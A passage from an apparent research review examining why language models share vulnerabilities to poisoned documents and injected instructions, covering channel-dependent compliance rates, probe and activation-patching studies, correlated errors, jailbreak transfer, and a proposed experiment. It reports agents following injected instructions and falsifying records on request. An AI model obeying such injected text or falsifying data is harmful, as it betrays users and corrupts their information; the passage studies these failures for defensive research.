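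Wu and colleagues compared the shift in internal activity caused by reversal with the shift caused by shuffling at 24 depths in the model. The average cosine similarity between the two shifts was 0.515, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Features specific to the reversal outnumbered those that responded to any change of text by 2.4 to 1 on average. Gemma still recommended riskier stocks, and they conclude that the model represents the manipulation but doesn't use that information in its decisions. *Sell Me This Stock* reports that intervening directly on the model's internal activity recovered less than 6% of the lost safety.

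A simpler explanation is that the features may encode the content of the false data rather than the fact that it is false. A model that believed both the reversed and the shuffled scores would still represent them differently, because they are different data. Distinguishing these explanations would require checking whether the same features stay inactive when a table with the reversed pattern is true. The similarities also changed in size with another type of autoencoder on four layers, though the broad trends held. The flagged turns are better evidence that a model can detect false data and follow it anyway, because in those turns the model stated that the figures looked wrong.

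But reliance on supplied text can't be unconditional. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false write-ups about Jenkins, Log4j and Spring, and in *ToolGate* agents gave up a correct answer for a tool's wrong one only 14% of the time. It is also unclear whether models that are better at grounding are easier to mislead. Wu and colleagues report that the share of turns with unsuitable stocks was higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (93%) than for Qwen2.5-7B (65%), but Claude's rate was already 78% with true data. Ministral 3 14B, whose lists changed the most (0.67), had one of the lowest rates of unsuitable recommendations.

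### Weak separation of instructions from data

Developers train models to give different weight to text from the developer, the user and tools. But the model receives all of this text in a single stream, so it has to infer the authority of each passage from cues such as its position, the markers around it and its wording. An injected instruction can have enough of these cues to pass for a legitimate one. Since all the major developers build their agents this way, their models could share this weakness even if they had no training data in common.

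This predicts that the same words will succeed at different rates depending on where they appear. Syed and Yasaei tested the user message, the tool, and other placements. The table gives the percentage of malicious instructions that the models followed.

| Where the instruction appeared | Agent-oriented models | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| User message, with tools available | 52.5 | 77.7 |
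| System message (the developer's standing instructions) | 49.7 | 56.5 |
| Tool description or output | 41 | 42 |

The models never took the malicious action when there was no malicious instruction. The low rate for tools fits a learned ranking of sources, but the rates for system and user messages fit it less well. Developers usually intend the system message to outrank the user message, yet both groups of models followed the instruction more often when it was in the user message. The models seem to weigh cues loosely more than they follow a fixed hierarchy.

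In another control, Syed and Yasaei presented the poisoned tool description as plain catalogue text about a tool that the model could not call. Success fell from 53.3% to 25.5% on agent-oriented models and from 46.1% to 26.3% on general-purpose ones. About half of the description's effect therefore depended on presenting it as part of a working tool, but roughly a quarter of the instructions still succeeded as plain text.

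They also studied the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B, which respond very differently to instructions from tools. For each of 50 poisoned tool descriptions, they built four prompts by making the instruction either malicious or harmless and placing it in either the user message or the tool description. They then tested whether a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, could distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones of the same length.

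The probes were right 87–99% of the time on Llama and 94–100% on GPT-OSS when trained and tested on the same channel. When trained on one channel and tested on the other, they did little better than guessing, with accuracies of 50% and 55% at the deepest layer tested in Llama and about 50% across the middle layers of GPT-OSS. Neither model seems to have a single signal for malicious text that a simple probe can read wherever the text appears. That would fit weak separation, but user messages and tool descriptions also differ in style, and that alone could mislead a probe.

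Syed and Yasaei used activation patching to find out what drives the output. They copied the internal activity at one layer from the malicious prompt into the harmless one, or the reverse, and measured whether the output moved towards that of the source prompt. In Llama, patching at layers 48 and 64 of 80 moved the output in both directions, while patching at layer 32 had no clear effect. The two prompts led to different first tokens in only 6 of the 50 cases. At the two deeper layers, patching switched the first token to the malicious version in five of those six cases and to the harmless version in all six. In GPT-OSS, the effect grew from 8% of the full difference at the first layer to 100% at the last.

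Syed and Yasaei take this as evidence that a representation of malicious content drives the models' behaviour. But late in the network, the copied activity contains most of what the model has computed about its next token, whatever the reason for that token. At the last layer, the effect has to be 100%. The experiment therefore shows roughly where in the network the output is determined. It can't show how the model distinguishes instructions from data, because the harmless prompts also contained instructions. The study also left out injections in tool outputs.

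Weak separation between users' instructions and other text does not easily explain why compliance depends so much on the requested action. In the industrial-records experiment of Watson and colleagues, Claude Sonnet often followed requests to falsify information but never requests to override its original instructions, even though both kinds appeared in the same places. A model that simply mistook a stranger's instructions for its user's should follow most of them, unless it would refuse the more drastic ones even from its user. Weak separation also does little to explain why agents accept false claims, since an agent can believe a travel page without mistaking it for an instruction.

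### Shared origins

Most developers train their models on overlapping collections of web text and then tune them with similar methods, sometimes on data generated by other models. The models could therefore learn the same misconceptions and the same tendency to treat certain kinds of content as reliable, and so make the same mistakes on the same input.

The largest tests of this idea use ordinary exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions on one leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% if models picked wrong answers at random. Across 71 models on another leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

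The random baseline is too low because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts 75% of all mistakes and the other two split the rest evenly. Two unrelated models would then choose the same wrong answer on 59% of the questions they both got wrong, almost exactly the rate on the second leaderboard. An option could be tempting because the models' training data overlap, or because the question would mislead any reader.

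Kim and colleagues estimate that sharing a developer raised agreement between models modestly, by 6.6 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2.2 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more often. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 5 points more often than two average models on the first leaderboard, and about 13.5 points more often on the second.

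Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each model was right or wrong. It corrects for accuracy but counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Their own measure, CAPA, has the same form as kappa but calculates the observed agreement from the probability that each model gives to each option:

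$$ c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_i p_1(o_i)\,p_2(o_i)$$

Here *D* is the set of questions, and $p_1(o_i)$ and $p_2(o_i)$ are the probabilities that the two models assign to option $o_i$ of question *x*. The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average chance that the two models would choose the same option. The expected agreement is the same average for two unrelated models of equal accuracy that spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. CAPA therefore has the same problem with tempting answers.

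Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared models of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, but tuning models to follow instructions strengthened it. For example, the CAPA similarity score between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which come from different developers, rose from 0.04 to 0.17 after such tuning. The researchers think similar tuning data is the likely reason. If so, the later stages of training may contribute more to the similarity between models than the web text they are first trained on.

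Smaller studies of exam questions also suggest that different models make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had guessed, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer, but the actual share varied by question and was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%. An error in the answer key would produce the same pattern, because models that gave the right answer would appear to share a mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that preserves each model's tendency to favour certain options. It finds that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share some confident wrong answers on difficult science questions. The analysis covers only 46 questions, one comparison is not statistically significant, and the paper names flawed questions as a possible cause.

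None of these four studies tested poisoned content, and shared exam mistakes are only a loose analogy for it. Two models can make the same mistake on an exam because they learned the same falsehood in training, but an invented claim about new software is not in any model's training data. Similar training could still make models equally willing to believe a document containing that claim.

If shared origins were the main cause, models from the same family should agree on poisoned content much more than models from different families. Noise-like strings optimised on one Qwen model did transfer mainly to other Qwen models, but injections in ordinary language show this family pattern much less. In the competition, attacks that had succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while attacks that had succeeded against Opus worked widely on other developers' models. The jailbreak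 study described earlier found that models trained by the same recipe agreed on particular prompts only slightly more than other models did.

Two models from the same developer can also treat channels differently. In Syed and Yasaei's tests, GLM 4.5 Air followed instructions 26.5 percentage points less often when they came from tools than when they were in the user message, while GLM 4.6 followed them at nearly the same rate in both cases.

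### Study design

The way researchers obtain their items can also produce agreement between models. Park and colleagues refined their write-ups in pilot rounds, used practice challenges with little documentation in English, and, in the full pipeline, withheld correct write-ups where necessary to create an information monopoly. These are reasonable ways to study a worst case, but they provide little evidence about whether the models would agree on ordinary items.

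Attackers can also make items alike. Participants in the competition adapted attacks from one model to another, and Dziemian and colleagues point out that they may also have arrived at similar attacks because they knew the same published techniques. Successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply at about the time participants found attacks that worked on many models. A single idea that spreads this way can appear in the data as dozens of shared weaknesses.

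Selecting attacks that succeeded against one model can also hide how much models agree. The researchers released 95 attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL but transferred to none of the closed models. Some may exploit a quirk of Qwen, but others may have beaten it once by luck and would also fail if repeated on Qwen.

The most general problem is that items differ in difficulty for mundane reasons. In the imaginary collection from earlier, 100 attacks work half the time and 900 work one time in fifty. Suppose the 900 are weak only because the harness usually cuts off the page before the injection. Two models with these success rates would share about 25 successes in one run each, whereas we would expect fewer than 5 by chance if all the attacks were equally strong. The lift would be about 5.5, higher than for any pair of models in *TRAP*, but it would reflect the harness rather than the models.

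If the models agree only because of how the studies were designed, the agreement should largely disappear on items that nobody selected for having misled a model, once researchers account for features such as buttons and cut-off pages. The results of Li and colleagues don't fit this well. They did not select their made-up facts this way, yet all four models nearly always repeated the false claim when it was the only one available. Selection also doesn't easily explain why Opus 4.6 rejected all three false claims about well-documented vulnerabilities but adopted others written by the same researchers.

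### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The explanations differ most in their predictions of what happens when a researcher changes the evidence, moves the same text to another channel, or compares models within and across families.

| Explanation | Adding a file that refutes the content | Moving the same text to another channel | Agreement within a family and across families |
|---|---|---|---|
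| Missing evidence | Much less uptake of false claims on every model | Little change | Similar, unless the models' knowledge differs |
| Reliance on supplied text | Some uptake remains, even where the model knows better | More uptake from sources that training rewards the model for using | Depends on how each developer trained for grounding |
| Weak separation | Little change for injected instructions | Large change for injected instructions | Depends on how each developer trained the model to rank sources |
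| Shared origins | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Higher within a family |
| Study design | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Close to chance everywhere on new, unselected items |

A single experiment could vary all three on a fixed set of, say, 60 items. Half would be false claims and half injected instructions, each written by a different person who had never tried it on a model. Every agent would see each item with a file that shows whether to accept it and, in separate runs, with an irrelevant file of the same length. For an injected instruction, the useful file could be a note from the user listing which actions they allow. Each item would appear with the same wording in the user message, a tool description and a tool output.

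With three models from each of four families and ten runs of every combination, this comes to 43,200 runs, about 1.6 times the number of undefended runs in *INFUSE*. The researchers would also need clean runs of each task and a log of whether the poisoned content reached the model. Before any of these runs, they should ask each model about the relevant facts without documents, to distinguish models that lack the knowledge from those that have it and follow the false claim anyway.

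The repeated runs are most useful for comparing families. The twelve models form 12 pairs within families and 54 across them. For each pair, the researchers could calculate kappa from single runs and compare it with the kappa between two runs of the same model. If models from different families agree with each other as much as each agrees with itself, the outcome depends almost entirely on the item. If agreement is clearly higher within families, even after adjusting for each item's average success rate, shared training is the best explanation.
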